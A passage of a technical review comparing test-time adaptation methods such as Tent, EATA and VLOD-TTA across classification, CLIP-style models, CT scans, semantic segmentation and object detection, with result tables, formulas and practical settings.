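Results for "ViT-B/16" are hard to compare because researchers use different pretrained weights under that name. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, Jung and colleagues report 31.6% accuracy for the unadapted model, Kim and colleagues report 37.9%, and Han and colleagues report 44.2%. Tent added 19.6, 8.3 and 4.8 points, respectively. This supports the view that gains shrink as the source model improves, although Han and colleagues also ran all the corruptions in one sequence without resetting the model, which makes adaptation harder.

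Within a single transformer, the pattern is partly reversed. The table gives accuracies reported by Jung and colleagues. DeYO is a successor to Tent that also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape.

| Corruption | Unadapted (%) | Tent (%) | DeYO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55.4 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Contrast | 44.3 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.8 | 44.6 | 54.7 |
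| Snow | 15.8 | 18.1 | 67.2 |
| Frost | 26.6 | 21.2 | 65.8 |

Tent removed 44% of the errors on brightness, where the model was already right more than half the time, but lowered accuracy on frost. Initial accuracy alone does not determine how well Tent works, because Gaussian noise and snow started within a point of each other and ended 26 points apart. DeYO also updates normalization parameters, and its results on snow and frost show that the transformer could adapt to both, so Tent's failure came from the plain entropy loss.

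Transformers pretrained without labels produce features rather than class probabilities, so an operator has to add a trained classifier before there is any prediction entropy to minimize. Rusak and colleagues obtained their gains on such a transformer with DINO's own loss, so those gains provide little evidence about Tent.

### Strong backbones on long streams

Press and colleagues tested EATA and RDumb, but not plain Tent, with nine backbones on the long CCC streams. The table shows percent accuracy on the Medium level for seven of the nine. MaxViT combines attention with convolutions, and Swin restricts attention to local windows.

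| Source model | Unadapted | EATA | RDumb | Gain with RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 27.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50, robust augmentation | 38.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 13.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, robust augmentation | 47.8 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| MaxViT | 45.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 | 4.8 |
| Swin | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 3.3 |

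Among the convolutional networks, the gain falls steadily as the unadapted model improves, but this pattern does not hold across the whole table. The robust ResNeXt-101 was the most accurate model before adaptation and gained 10.6 points, while Swin was among the weaker ones and gained 3.3. Convolutional networks gain more partly because their normalization statistics are replaced, which accounts for about half of the ordinary ResNet-50's gain.

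The ViT-B/16 is the one model here that EATA made worse. On the Hard level the damage was greater:

| Source model | Unadapted | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.0 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
| MaxViT | 22.0 | 15.4 | 22.0 |
| Swin | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

EATA raised the same ViT's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4% on a shorter sequence of 750,000 ImageNet-C images, so a short test would not have revealed the problem. Strengthening EATA's penalty did not stabilize the transformer. Resets helped on the Medium level, which suggests that accumulated updates caused the harm there. Resets gave little or no benefit on the Hard level, so a transformer might do as well without adaptation on a very difficult stream.

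The robust models in these comparisons were trained on randomly altered images. Adversarial training instead uses images with small changes calculated to make the network fail. Neither the ImageNet-C comparison by Rusak and colleagues nor the nine backbones of Press and colleagues include an adversarially trained model, so their results do not show whether Tent would help one. Rusak and colleagues do test "domain-adversarial" training, but that method makes source and target features hard to tell apart and does not defend against attacks. Adversarial training also tends to make predictions less confident, so a filter with a fixed entropy threshold, such as EATA's, might discard far more inputs than intended.

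### Computing entropy from text prompts

CLIP and similar image-text models have no fixed list of classes. The operator writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and a text encoder turns it into a vector $t_c$ of length 1. An image encoder turns the image into a vector $z$, also of length 1. The class probabilities are then

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, z^{\top} t_c)}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\, z^{\top} t_k)}$$

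where the learned factor $\kappa$ is about 100 in the released CLIP models. Entropy minimization uses these probabilities exactly as before. If an image has similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20 to three descriptions, the logits are 25, 23 and 20, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the entropy is 0.40. Without $\kappa$, the entropy would be 1.098, almost the maximum of 1.099, and there would be hardly any gradient. Code that omits the factor would thus appear to run while barely adapting.

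The entropy depends on which classes the operator lists and how the prompts describe them. If the correct class is missing from the list, the update still makes the model more confident in a wrong class.

Bao and colleagues update γ and β in the normalization layers of the image encoder. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, that is 39,936 parameters, which matches one γ and one β for each of 768 channels in 26 layers, one layer more than in the ordinary ViT-B/16. The text vectors stay fixed and replace the frozen classifier. Because $z$ always has length 1, the model cannot become more confident just by enlarging the final features, as an ordinary network can, but it can still collapse through changes to β.

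The table gives percent accuracy on streams that mix all of a benchmark's corruptions or styles. Averaging the text vectors from several prompts improves CLIP even without adaptation, so the fair baseline for Tent is the column with the same seven prompts.

| Test data and image encoder | One prompt | Seven prompts | Tent | Ramen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
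| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-L/14 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| DomainNet, ViT-B/32 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 55.7 | 57.1 |

Tent gained between 4.1 and 5.6 points on the corruptions and 0.1 on the mixed styles of DomainNet. These gains are close to the best Tent could achieve, because Bao and colleagues searched for a learning rate on each data set and reported the best configuration. On DomainNet they chose a rate of 0.000001, at which Tent barely changes the model. Their optimizer moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate at each step, so even 5,000 steps in one direction would change a scale by only 0.005.

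Ramen reduces the problem of mixed streams by choosing which past images to learn from. For each new image, it finds earlier images with similar vectors, taking equally many from each predicted class where possible. It combines their stored entropy gradients into one update, makes its prediction and restores the source parameters. On CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the images it chose had the same corruption as the new one, compared with 6.7% of images chosen at random.

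This selection recovered another 2.5 to 5.8 points on the corruption benchmarks and 1.4 on DomainNet. A large pretrained model can still benefit from entropy minimization on a mixed stream, although the gain on DomainNet's styles is small. Processing 150,000 CIFAR-100-C images took about 14 minutes with Ramen, 9.5 with Tent and 5.5 without adaptation. Ramen used 14.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, about twice as much as plain entropy minimization.

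### Models for CT scans

Medical scans complicate the calculation because one patient can have several abnormalities at once. Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?*, studied two image-text models for three-dimensional chest scans, CT-CLIP and fVLM. Each abnormality $j$ has a prompt for its presence and one for its absence. If the scan's similarities to them are $s_j^+$ and $s_j^-$, the probability that the abnormality is present is

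$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j^+}}{e^{s_j^+} + e^{s_j^-}}$$

These probabilities do not have to add up to 1 across abnormalities. Entropy computed over all of them as if they were competing classes would favor a single finding, even in a patient with four. Computing entropy separately for each abnormality avoids this, but its gradient vanishes as $p_j$ approaches 0.5.

Mahdizadeh and colleagues updated γ and β in selected blocks of the image encoder, taking two Adam steps per scan at a learning rate of 0.00001, then restoring the source values. On scans from the collection used to train CT-CLIP, Tent barely changed the average AUC over 18 abnormalities (from 0.713 to 0.712), but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.5%. With fVLM, AUC was unchanged to three decimals. Two steps at that rate move each parameter by only about 0.00002, so the experiment shows that very cautious updates bring no benefit, and a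 higher rate might have helped or harmed.

They attribute Tent's poor result to its suppressing abnormalities that occur together. The CT-CLIP figures do not fit this explanation well. With Tent, recall rose from 69.8% to 71.2% and precision fell from 29.6% to 28.3%, so the model reported more findings.

Their own method, CARVE, estimates how many abnormalities a scan contains by adding up the probabilities. It then raises that many of the highest probabilities and lowers the rest. They report that it increased CT-CLIP's AUC from 0.713 to 0.749 and fVLM's from 0.687 to 0.721. But on two data sets, all six measures for fVLM, including precision, recall and accuracy, rose by between 4.9% and 5.2% of their original values. Such different measures rarely rise by such similar proportions, so the fVLM gains need replication before anyone relies on them.

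On scans from another institution, the choice of source model mattered much more than Tent. Unadapted CT-CLIP had an AUC of 0.499, no better than chance, while unadapted fVLM had 0.612. Input preparation also mattered. On the original collection, reducing each scan from 240 slices to 40 lowered CT-CLIP's AUC from 0.713 to 0.588, and Tent raised it only to 0.591.

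## Semantic segmentation and object detection

Most of the results so far concern models that make one prediction per image. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, and an object detector produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, each with its own class scores, so entropy minimization can use far more predictions per image. This can make adapting to a single image worthwhile in segmentation. In detection, however, applying the classification method unchanged has made models much worse, mainly because of the normalization statistics.

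### Averaging entropy over pixels

For segmentation, Tent computes the usual prediction entropy at each pixel and averages. If $P$ is the set of pixels in the batch and $\hat y_{p,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $p$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_c \hat y_{p,c}\log \hat y_{p,c}$$

Dividing by $|P|$ matters with SGD because a 1080 × 1920 image has about two million pixels, so summing the entropies instead of averaging them makes a plain gradient step about two million times as long. Adam largely cancels this factor. *On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Volpi, De Jorge et al., 2022) describes the loss as an average but prints it as a sum, so anyone who copies the formula should divide it by $|P|$.

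A single image can serve as a batch because all its pixels share γ and β. Confidently classified pixels can therefore change the predicted classes of uncertain ones through updates to these parameters, as confidently classified images do in a classification batch. Batch normalization also averages over positions, so one large image supplies many values per channel. At an eighth of full resolution, a 1080 × 1920 image supplies 135 × 240 = 32,400, while the last layers of ResNet-50 get only 49 from an ordinary ImageNet image, or 3,136 from a batch of 64.

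These counts overstate how much one image reveals about the stream, because its pixels are correlated. Suppose that any two values from the same image have correlation $\rho$ and that values from different images are independent. For estimating the mean over the stream, $n$ values from one image are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent values. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 32,400 values are worth about 10, while the 3,136 values from 64 images are worth about 540. Higher resolution barely helps, since one image can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ values. The statistics of a single street scene therefore depend heavily on what happens to be in view.

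Large classes also dominate the average. If road covers 40% of an image and pedestrians cover 0.5%, and their pixels are equally uncertain, road contributes 80 times as much to the loss. In the earlier ten-input example, the larger class shifted the shared β, which moved the smaller class in the same direction. The same can happen to pedestrians if fog makes their features resemble those of the road.

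### Intersection over union

Pixel error can hide the loss of a small class, so segmentation papers usually report intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels that the model correctly gives the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly gives the class, and $FN$ the number of the class's pixels that it misses. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes. If 1% of the pixels show pedestrians, the rest show road, and the model labels everything road, the pixel error is only 1%. But IoU is 99% for road and 0% for pedestrians, so mIoU is 49.5%.

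Medical papers more often report the Dice score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which is never lower than IoU. An IoU of 50% corresponds to a Dice score of 67%.

### From a video game to real streets

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on a network trained on images from the video game GTA and applied to Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs. The network, HRNet-W18, is a convolutional model that keeps high-resolution features throughout. It scored 28.8% mIoU without adaptation, 31.4% with new normalization statistics and 35.8% with offline Tent. The new statistics thus account for 37% of Tent's gain, a much smaller share than on the CIFAR corruptions.

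Tent reached 36.4% with episodic updating, which takes ten steps on each image before predicting it, so a single image evidently contained enough information for adaptation. This is 0.6 points higher than offline Tent, but the difference is too small to rank the two schedules when each has only one reported result. By the earlier estimate, ten steps and a final prediction take about as much computation as 21 forward passes, which is too slow to keep up with many cameras.

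*Unsupervised Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation Models without Source Data* (2021) also minimized entropy on one test image at a time. In the table, SYNTHIA contains rendered street scenes, SceneNet contains rendered indoor scenes, and SUN contains real indoor images. The last column shows results for the paper's own loss, which rewards consistent predictions. All scores are mIoU in percent.

| Shift | No adaptation | Entropy, one step | Entropy, five steps | Consistency, five steps |
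|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA to Cityscapes | 37.6 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 42.2 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 32.1 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| SceneNet to SUN | 26.5 | 27.3 | 28.8 | 28.4 |

One step per image gained less than a point on every shift, so it is unlikely to match the gains that Wang and colleagues got from ten. The best loss also varied with the shift. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation* (Janouskova, Shor and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that changing the loss could greatly improve standard methods, but that different methods and settings worked best on different kinds of shift.

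### Driving sequences

A car's camera produces a long series of similar frames, with occasional changes of weather or surroundings. Volpi and colleagues built the OASIS benchmark for this case. They trained DeepLab-V2, a convolutional segmentation network, on GTA and chose every method's settings on simulated driving sequences from SYNTHIA. They then ran each method once with those settings on 25 sequences of real images, each hundreds of frames long. Because no labels from the test sequences influenced the settings, this is one of the more realistic tests of Tent.

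The images came from ACDC, which contains scenes with real fog, rain, night and snow, and from Cityscapes with and without artificial fog and rain. Each method took one step on each frame and then made its prediction for it. The table shows the change in mIoU as a percentage of the unadapted score, so +10% on a score of 33.6 is a gain of 3.4 points.

| Method | ACDC | Cityscapes, artificial weather | Cityscapes, original |
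|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted mIoU | 33.6 | 38.3 | 45.2 |
| Statistics mixed with each frame separately | +2.4% | +1.9% | +1.2% |
| Statistics mixed and carried forward | +6.8% | +7.7% | −0.1% |
| Tent, restored after each frame | +4.9% | +3.1% | −1.2% |
| Tent, carried forward | +2.7% | +6.4% | −0.9% |
| Tent, carried forward, with labeled source images | +5.8% | +4.7% | +0.2% |
| Tent with resets triggered by class counts | +7.3% | +9.1% | +0.9% |
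| Tent with resets triggered by true labels | +10.9% | +12.2% | +1.9% |

Carrying the statistics forward worked better than mixing in each frame separately on both bad-weather sets. This fits the calculation above, in which one image gives a poor estimate of the stream's statistics. Carrying the statistics forward also beat plain Tent, although it needs no gradients. Tent with class-count resets did slightly better still, but on ACDC the difference was about 0.2 points of mIoU, far smaller than the variation between sequences.

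When Tent carries its updates forward, a class that is out of view for a while can disappear from the predictions. A car on a highway may encounter no pedestrians for many frames, and the updates from those frames can leave the model unable to recognize them later. To detect this, Volpi and colleagues compare the number of classes that the source model and the adapted model predict on recent frames:

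$$\psi_i = \sum_{j=i-K}^{i}\big[N_{\text{source}}(x_j) - N_{\text{adapted}}(x_j)\big]$$

The method restores the source model when $\psi_i$ exceeds a threshold. Because both models process the same frames, an empty highway lowers both counts and need not trigger a reset. The rule requires an extra forward pass through the source model for every frame and cannot detect a class that shrinks without vanishing. Resets based on true labels, which no deployed system has, gained about 50% more on ACDC, so a better trigger could help considerably.

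On ACDC, heavily altering the appearance of the training images helped more than adapting the model with Tent. The alterations raised the unadapted score from 29.5% to 33.6%, while adding Tent to the model trained without them raised it only to 31.5%. An operator with a finished model can't retrain it, but may be able to choose a more robust one.

### A transformer in bad weather

*From Question to Exploration*, by Yi, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the study most critical of entropy minimization in segmentation. They adapted SegFormer-B5, a transformer, to the four conditions in ACDC and to foggy and rainy versions of Cityscapes, mostly with one image per batch. They tested all four combinations of statistics and entropy updates. The table gives mIoU in percent. Its means are calculated from the six individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages do not match them.

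| Statistics | γ and β | ACDC fog | ACDC snow | Mean of six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Original | 68.2 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| One test image | Original | 62.0 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| Stored | Updated by entropy | 68.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| One test image (Tent) | Updated by entropy | 63.3 | 54.9 | 59.3 |
| Four test images (Tent) | Updated by entropy | 64.4 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

Replacing the stored normalization statistics with new ones caused all of the drop in performance, and entropy updates recovered about half of it. When the stored statistics were kept, entropy updates made almost no difference. Tent did not outperform the source model even with batches of up to ten images, and with batch renormalization it only matched the source model.

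Yi and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the difficulty of estimating statistics for pixels. They trained one model on the Cityscapes training images and another on the foggy test images, and recorded each model's statistics. During adaptation, Tent's statistics moved toward those of the model trained on fog but never matched them, because the earlier layers still produced features typical of the source data.

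They also emphasize class imbalance. Even when they adapted the model with the true labels, recall rose for most classes but precision fell for some rare ones. The model found more of the pixels in most classes, but it also wrongly assigned more pixels to some rare classes. Weighting individual pixels of rare classes more heavily did not help and sometimes hurt. Resampling whole image regions worked better.

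A third experiment suggests that γ and β were the wrong parameters to update in this network. Yi and colleagues replaced a growing share of the model's own labels with true ones. Accuracy improved greatly when they updated the other weights, but hardly at all when they updated only the batch-normalization parameters. In its standard implementation, SegFormer has layer normalization throughout its encoder and a single batch-normalization layer in its decoder. If the experiments updated only that layer, the lack of improvement is unsurprising and is weak evidence about convolutional networks, which have batch normalization throughout.

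Updating the attention layers by entropy minimization gave a mean mIoU of 61.5%, compared with 58.4% for Tent and 61.0% for the source model. However, the gain over the source model is only half a point, and the attention layers contain many more parameters that the updates could damage.

The strength of the source model may also explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. On what appears to be the same shift from GTA to Cityscapes, the model used by Yi and colleagues scored 68.6% without adaptation and 67.8% with Tent. HRNet-W18 started 40 points lower, so it had much more room to improve.

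Self-training had similar limits. When a single model learned from its own predicted labels, its average on ACDC fell from 56.3% to 42.7%. With a slowly changing teacher, the average fell only to 55.9%, and adding predictions averaged over altered copies of each image raised it to 58.4%. But the unadapted model scored even higher with the same averaging, so adaptation added no benefit beyond the averaging.

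### Medical scans

In medicine, the test data may consist of one patient's scan. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) reports that, for breast tumors, using statistics from a single test image worsened results. Tent's mean Dice score was 0.52, compared with 0.63 for a reduced version of the paper's method. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* also states that entropy minimization alone tends to cause overconfidence and cumulative drift when batches are small and the shift is strong.

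Entropy averaged over pixels also doesn't measure shape, so a segmented heart chamber with a hole in it can have very low entropy. *Progressive Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) therefore trains a separate model on source data to score how plausible a segmentation is, and adapts the segmentation network to improve that score. On one shift between heart-scan collections, it beat the next best method by about 9% in Dice for the left ventricle and 5% for the heart muscle. The advantage was smaller where the first segmentation was already good. Training the scoring model requires source data, so the method qualifies as fully test-time adaptation only if the developer supplies that model.

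An operator can also limit the damage from a bad update by comparing the masks before and after it. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) calculates the largest Dice loss that accepting the adapted mask could cause, whatever the true mask is. If two masks each contain 100 pixels and share 90, the worst case is a true object consisting only of the ten pixels that the adapted mask dropped. The original mask would then score $20/110 \approx 0.18$ and the adapted mask 0, a loss of 0.18. The operator could reject any adapted mask whose worst-case loss exceeds a chosen limit. The calculation does not show whether the adapted mask is better, and a strict limit would also reject large improvements.

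### Why detection is harder

An object detector predicts a box and a class for each object. Both come from the same features, so updating γ and β also moves the boxes. Prediction entropy depends only on the class scores, so the loss does not penalize a box that moves off its object.

Most candidate boxes contain no object. If a detector has a background class and 20 of its 1,000 candidates contain objects, 98% of the boxes in the entropy average are background. This is a particular problem after a distribution shift. *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that shifted detectors often miss objects because they label the boxes around them as background. If fog lowers a pedestrian's probability to 0.4 and raises the background's to 0.6, minimizing entropy raises the background probability further.

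The detector then discards most candidate boxes by removing those with low scores and, through non-maximum suppression, those that heavily overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class. A loss computed over all candidates therefore depends mostly on discarded boxes, while a loss computed over only the remaining boxes is unaffected by missed objects.

Because detectors process large images in small batches, many keep their batch-normalization statistics fixed during training. The later layers of such a detector are never trained on activations normalized with statistics from the current batch, so switching to those statistics at test time is a substantial change even when the images have not shifted.

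### Mean average precision

The usual detection metric, mean average precision (mAP), depends on how the predicted boxes rank by score. A detection is correct if its class is right and its box overlaps enough with a true box that no higher-scoring detection has matched. Overlap is measured by IoU, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Moving down the ranked list gives a precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) at each level of recall (the share of true objects found). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while the mAP reported for the COCO data set also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

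Suppose an image has two objects of one class, and the three highest-scoring detections are correct, wrong and correct. Under the usual convention, which takes the best precision at each recall level or any higher one, average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. If adaptation moves the wrong detection to the top, average precision falls to 0.67, even though the boxes and labels haven't changed. An update that raises all scores without changing their order leaves average precision unchanged, but it can cause more false alarms in a system that shows every box above a fixed score.

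### Entropy baselines in a two-stage detector

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested Tent on Faster R-CNN in *STFAR*. This detector first proposes regions that may contain objects, then classifies each region and refines its box. Both stages use features from a shared backbone network, in this case a ResNet-50. The Tent baseline lowers the entropy of the detector's predictions by updating the backbone's batch-normalization layers. The statistics-only baseline updates those layers' means and variances with moving averages.

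The table compares them with several alternatives on corrupted versions of COCO and Pascal VOC (COCO-C and Pascal-C) and on Cityscapes with artificial fog. Self-training uses a teacher model's confident detections, including their boxes, as labels. TTAC aligns feature clusters with those of the source data. STFAR combines self-training with feature alignment. Scores are mAP for COCO-C and foggy Cityscapes and AP50 for Pascal-C, all in percent.

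| Method | COCO-C | Pascal-C | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.9 | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| Statistics only | 4.7 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Tent | 3.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| SHOT | 18.6 | 33.8 | 23.0 |
| Self-training | 22.6 | 28.8 | 23.1 |
| Feature alignment (TTAC) | 23.0 | 43.4 | 20.9 |
| Both (STFAR) | 24.7 | 46.1 | 25.1 |

Tent lowered the unadapted detector's score by more than half on all three data sets, mostly because of the new normalization statistics. These account for 91% of the loss on COCO-C, 70% on Pascal-C and all of it on foggy Cityscapes. On COCO images with changed brightness, the new statistics alone reduced the score from 38.4% to 15.2%. The shift in these images is too mild to explain the fall, which can be explained by the detector never having been trained to use such statistics.

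Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. On COCO images with snow, they used the STFAR loss to update only γ and β. mAP was 7.3% when the normalization statistics changed during adaptation and 24.6% when they were frozen, compared with 19.8% for the unadapted detector. Updating the backbone's other weights and leaving batch normalization alone gave 29.5%. Tent's poor result is therefore weak evidence against entropy as a loss for detectors. A fair test would keep the stored statistics. SHOT, whose loss also includes prediction entropy, improved on the source model on every data set.

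Self-training supplies labels for boxes as well as classes, but it can collapse. On Pascal images with defocus blur, self-training alone reduced AP50 from 16.7% to 2.6%, while STFAR raised it to 34.8%. STFAR's alignment term evidently prevented the collapse, but it requires feature statistics from source data, so STFAR and TTAC are not fully test-time methods.

*Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same scores as Chen and colleagues for Tent and statistics-only adaptation in every column of its corruption tables. These scores appear to be copied, so they do not independently confirm the failure. The SHOT scores also match, but those for self-training and STFAR differ. Self-training scores 39.3% on Pascal-C, compared with 28.8% in Chen and colleagues, which puts it above SHOT instead of below, so the ranking of methods seems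 to depend partly on implementation and tuning.

### Aligning features in changing weather

Yoo and colleagues tested statistics-only adaptation, self-training and feature alignment, but not an entropy loss, on a stream that keeps changing. They ran a Faster R-CNN on COCO images in batches of four, going through 15 corruptions in sequence without resets and then the clean images.

Their own method freezes the detector and trains small added layers called adapters, whose parameters amount to less than 1% of the model's. Its loss compares the average features of the stream, $\mu_{te}$, with those of 2,000 training images, $\mu_{tr}$. They use the training variance $\Sigma_{tr}$ for both, so the divergence between the two distributions reduces to

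$$\frac{1}{2}(\mu_{tr}-\mu_{te})^{\top}\Sigma_{tr}^{-1}(\mu_{tr}-\mu_{te})$$

They apply this to whole images and, separately for each class, to the boxes. They exclude boxes with a background probability of 0.5 or more, which removes most of the background. The table gives mAP in percent for a ResNet-50 backbone, averaged over the 15 corruptions and the clean images. These averages are calculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages leave out the clean images.

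| Method | Mean mAP | mAP on clean images at the end | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 |
| Mixed statistics | 17.7 | 43.4 | 25.8 |
| Feature alignment, all weights (ActMAD) | 12.0 | 34.3 | 9.6 |
| Self-training, all weights | 16.1 | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Feature alignment by class, adapters | 22.2 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| The same, skipping unneeded updates | 21.9 | 42.8 | 21.2 |

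Mixing stored and batch statistics did not reduce accuracy, in sharp contrast to the statistics-only results in STFAR. Yoo and colleagues gave the stored statistics the weight of 128 images, so each batch of four contributed only 3%. On simulated driving scenes with changing weather and light, this mixture raised mAP from 35.9% to 37.7%. A moving average that carried changes in the statistics from one batch to the next lowered mAP to 27.3%, although it had helped on shorter sequences that moved between clear weather and fog.

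On COCO, which has 80 classes, giving rare classes more weight raised the score for aligning features by class from 18.9% to 22.2%. The same weighting lowered the score from 23.4% to 21.7% on sequences with only six classes, in which the weather changed gradually between clear and fog or rain.

### Entropy in text-prompted detectors

More recent detectors accept a list of class names as text. Grounding DINO is a transformer that combines text and image features early, while YOLO-World is a faster convolutional detector that combines them later. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) builds an entropy baseline for both. The baseline computes class probabilities for each box much as CLIP does for a whole image, then averages the entropy over the boxes. YOLO-World has about 8,400 candidate boxes per image and Grounding DINO about 900.

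This softmax has no background class, so a box around an empty patch of wall still gets probabilities for "person" and "dog", and minimizing entropy raises whichever is larger. In one example, 167 overlapping boxes surrounded a real person, with a top score of 0.14, and 45 boxes were scored as a dog that was not there, with a top score of 0.15. Both scores were below the detection threshold, but after ordinary entropy minimization the detector reported the dog.

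Belal and colleagues respond by giving more weight to boxes that agree with many others. They link boxes that have the same predicted class and overlap sufficiently, and weight each box by the size $m_i$ of its linked group:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i H(p_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = m_i^{1.1}$$

If each set of boxes in the example forms one group, the person's boxes together get about 16 times the weight of the dog's, instead of 3.7 times, and the detector then reports only the person.

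Each experiment adapted the model to one image at a time, taking one step before the prediction and restoring the model afterward. The baseline minimizes ordinary entropy by updating adapters. The full method, VLOD-TTA, adds the weights and selects text prompts for each image. Scores are mAP in percent.

| Test data | YOLO-World | With entropy | With VLOD-TTA | Grounding DINO | With entropy | With VLOD-TTA |
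|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolors | 26.9 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Clipart | 24.4 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Comics | 17.8 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| Cityscapes | 18.8 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| BDD100K driving scenes | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Low light | 35.2 | 35.8 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 37.3 |

Ordinary entropy minimization improved every score, though often by less than a point. It can therefore work for detectors when errors do not accumulate from one image to the next. In YOLO-World, updating batch-normalization parameters worked as well as updating adapters on the three kinds of artwork, reaching 28.4%, 26.7% and 20.6%. However, while one learning rate suited the adapters on all the data sets, the batch-normalization parameters did best with 0.01 on watercolors and 0.03 on clipart, and an operator could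 not have known these rates without labels.

Gains were small on driving scenes, where distant cars and pedestrians get few overlapping boxes. Weighting by group size cannot help much in these scenes, because a real but distant pedestrian may have a group no larger than a false detection's. On BDD100K, ordinary entropy minimization lowered YOLO-World's AP50 from 22.0% to 21.7%, even though mAP rose.

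The best parameters to adapt also depended on the detector. Adapting the image backbone helped most in YOLO-World but slightly reduced accuracy in Grounding DINO, where adapting the text encoder helped. Belal and colleagues attribute this to Grounding DINO's early mixing of text and image features and to its large image encoder, which overfits to a single image.

Taking an adaptation step on every image slows detection. YOLO-World processed 89 frames per second without adaptation, 22 with ordinary entropy minimization and 20 with VLOD-TTA. On COCO-C, VLOD-TTA raised Grounding DINO's mAP from 20.6% to 26.2% and its time per image from 211 to 532 milliseconds. The self-training method by Gao and colleagues, which learns additional text and image inputs and stores confident detections, reached 26.0% in 702 milliseconds and used three times as much memory as VLOD-TTA.

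Replacing the detector can improve accuracy about as much as adapting it. Gao and colleagues report that unadapted Grounding DINO reaches an AP50 of 44.8% on Pascal-C, close to the 45.2% for Faster R-CNN adapted with STFAR. Adapting Grounding DINO with their own method raised its AP50 to 56.2%.

### Changes to the adaptation procedure

These settings are reasonable starting points, though the evidence for them comes from only a few networks.

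| Choice | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Mean entropy over pixels | Mean entropy over the few hundred highest-scoring boxes, weighted by the size of overlapping groups |
| Class weighting | None at first | None at first; try it when there are many unequal classes |
| Statistics | Stored, or a mixture updated slowly over many frames | Stored, or a mixture in which each small batch has a weight of a few percent |
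| Schedule | Five to ten steps per image, then restore; for video, carry updates forward and reset when classes disappear | One step per image, predict, then restore |

If labeled images show that small classes suffer, a segmentation loss can average within each predicted class before averaging over classes:

$$L = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{p\in P_c}H(\hat y_p)$$

Here $C$ is the set of classes predicted in the image and $P_c$ is the set of pixels assigned to class $c$. Ten pixels mislabeled "train" would count as much as the whole road, so leaving out classes below a minimum area is safer. Yi and colleagues had poor results with pixel weights, so an operator should keep this change only if it improves mIoU on labeled images.

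With a few labeled images, an operator can check whether the updates are moving a detector's boxes off their objects by comparing AP50 with the score at a stricter overlap, such as 0.75. Without labels, the operator can occasionally run the source detector on the same images as the adapted one and compare how many boxes each places above the confidence threshold in each class. A sudden rise in the adapted detector's count suggests false alarms, and a fall suggests that the updates are making it classify objects as background.
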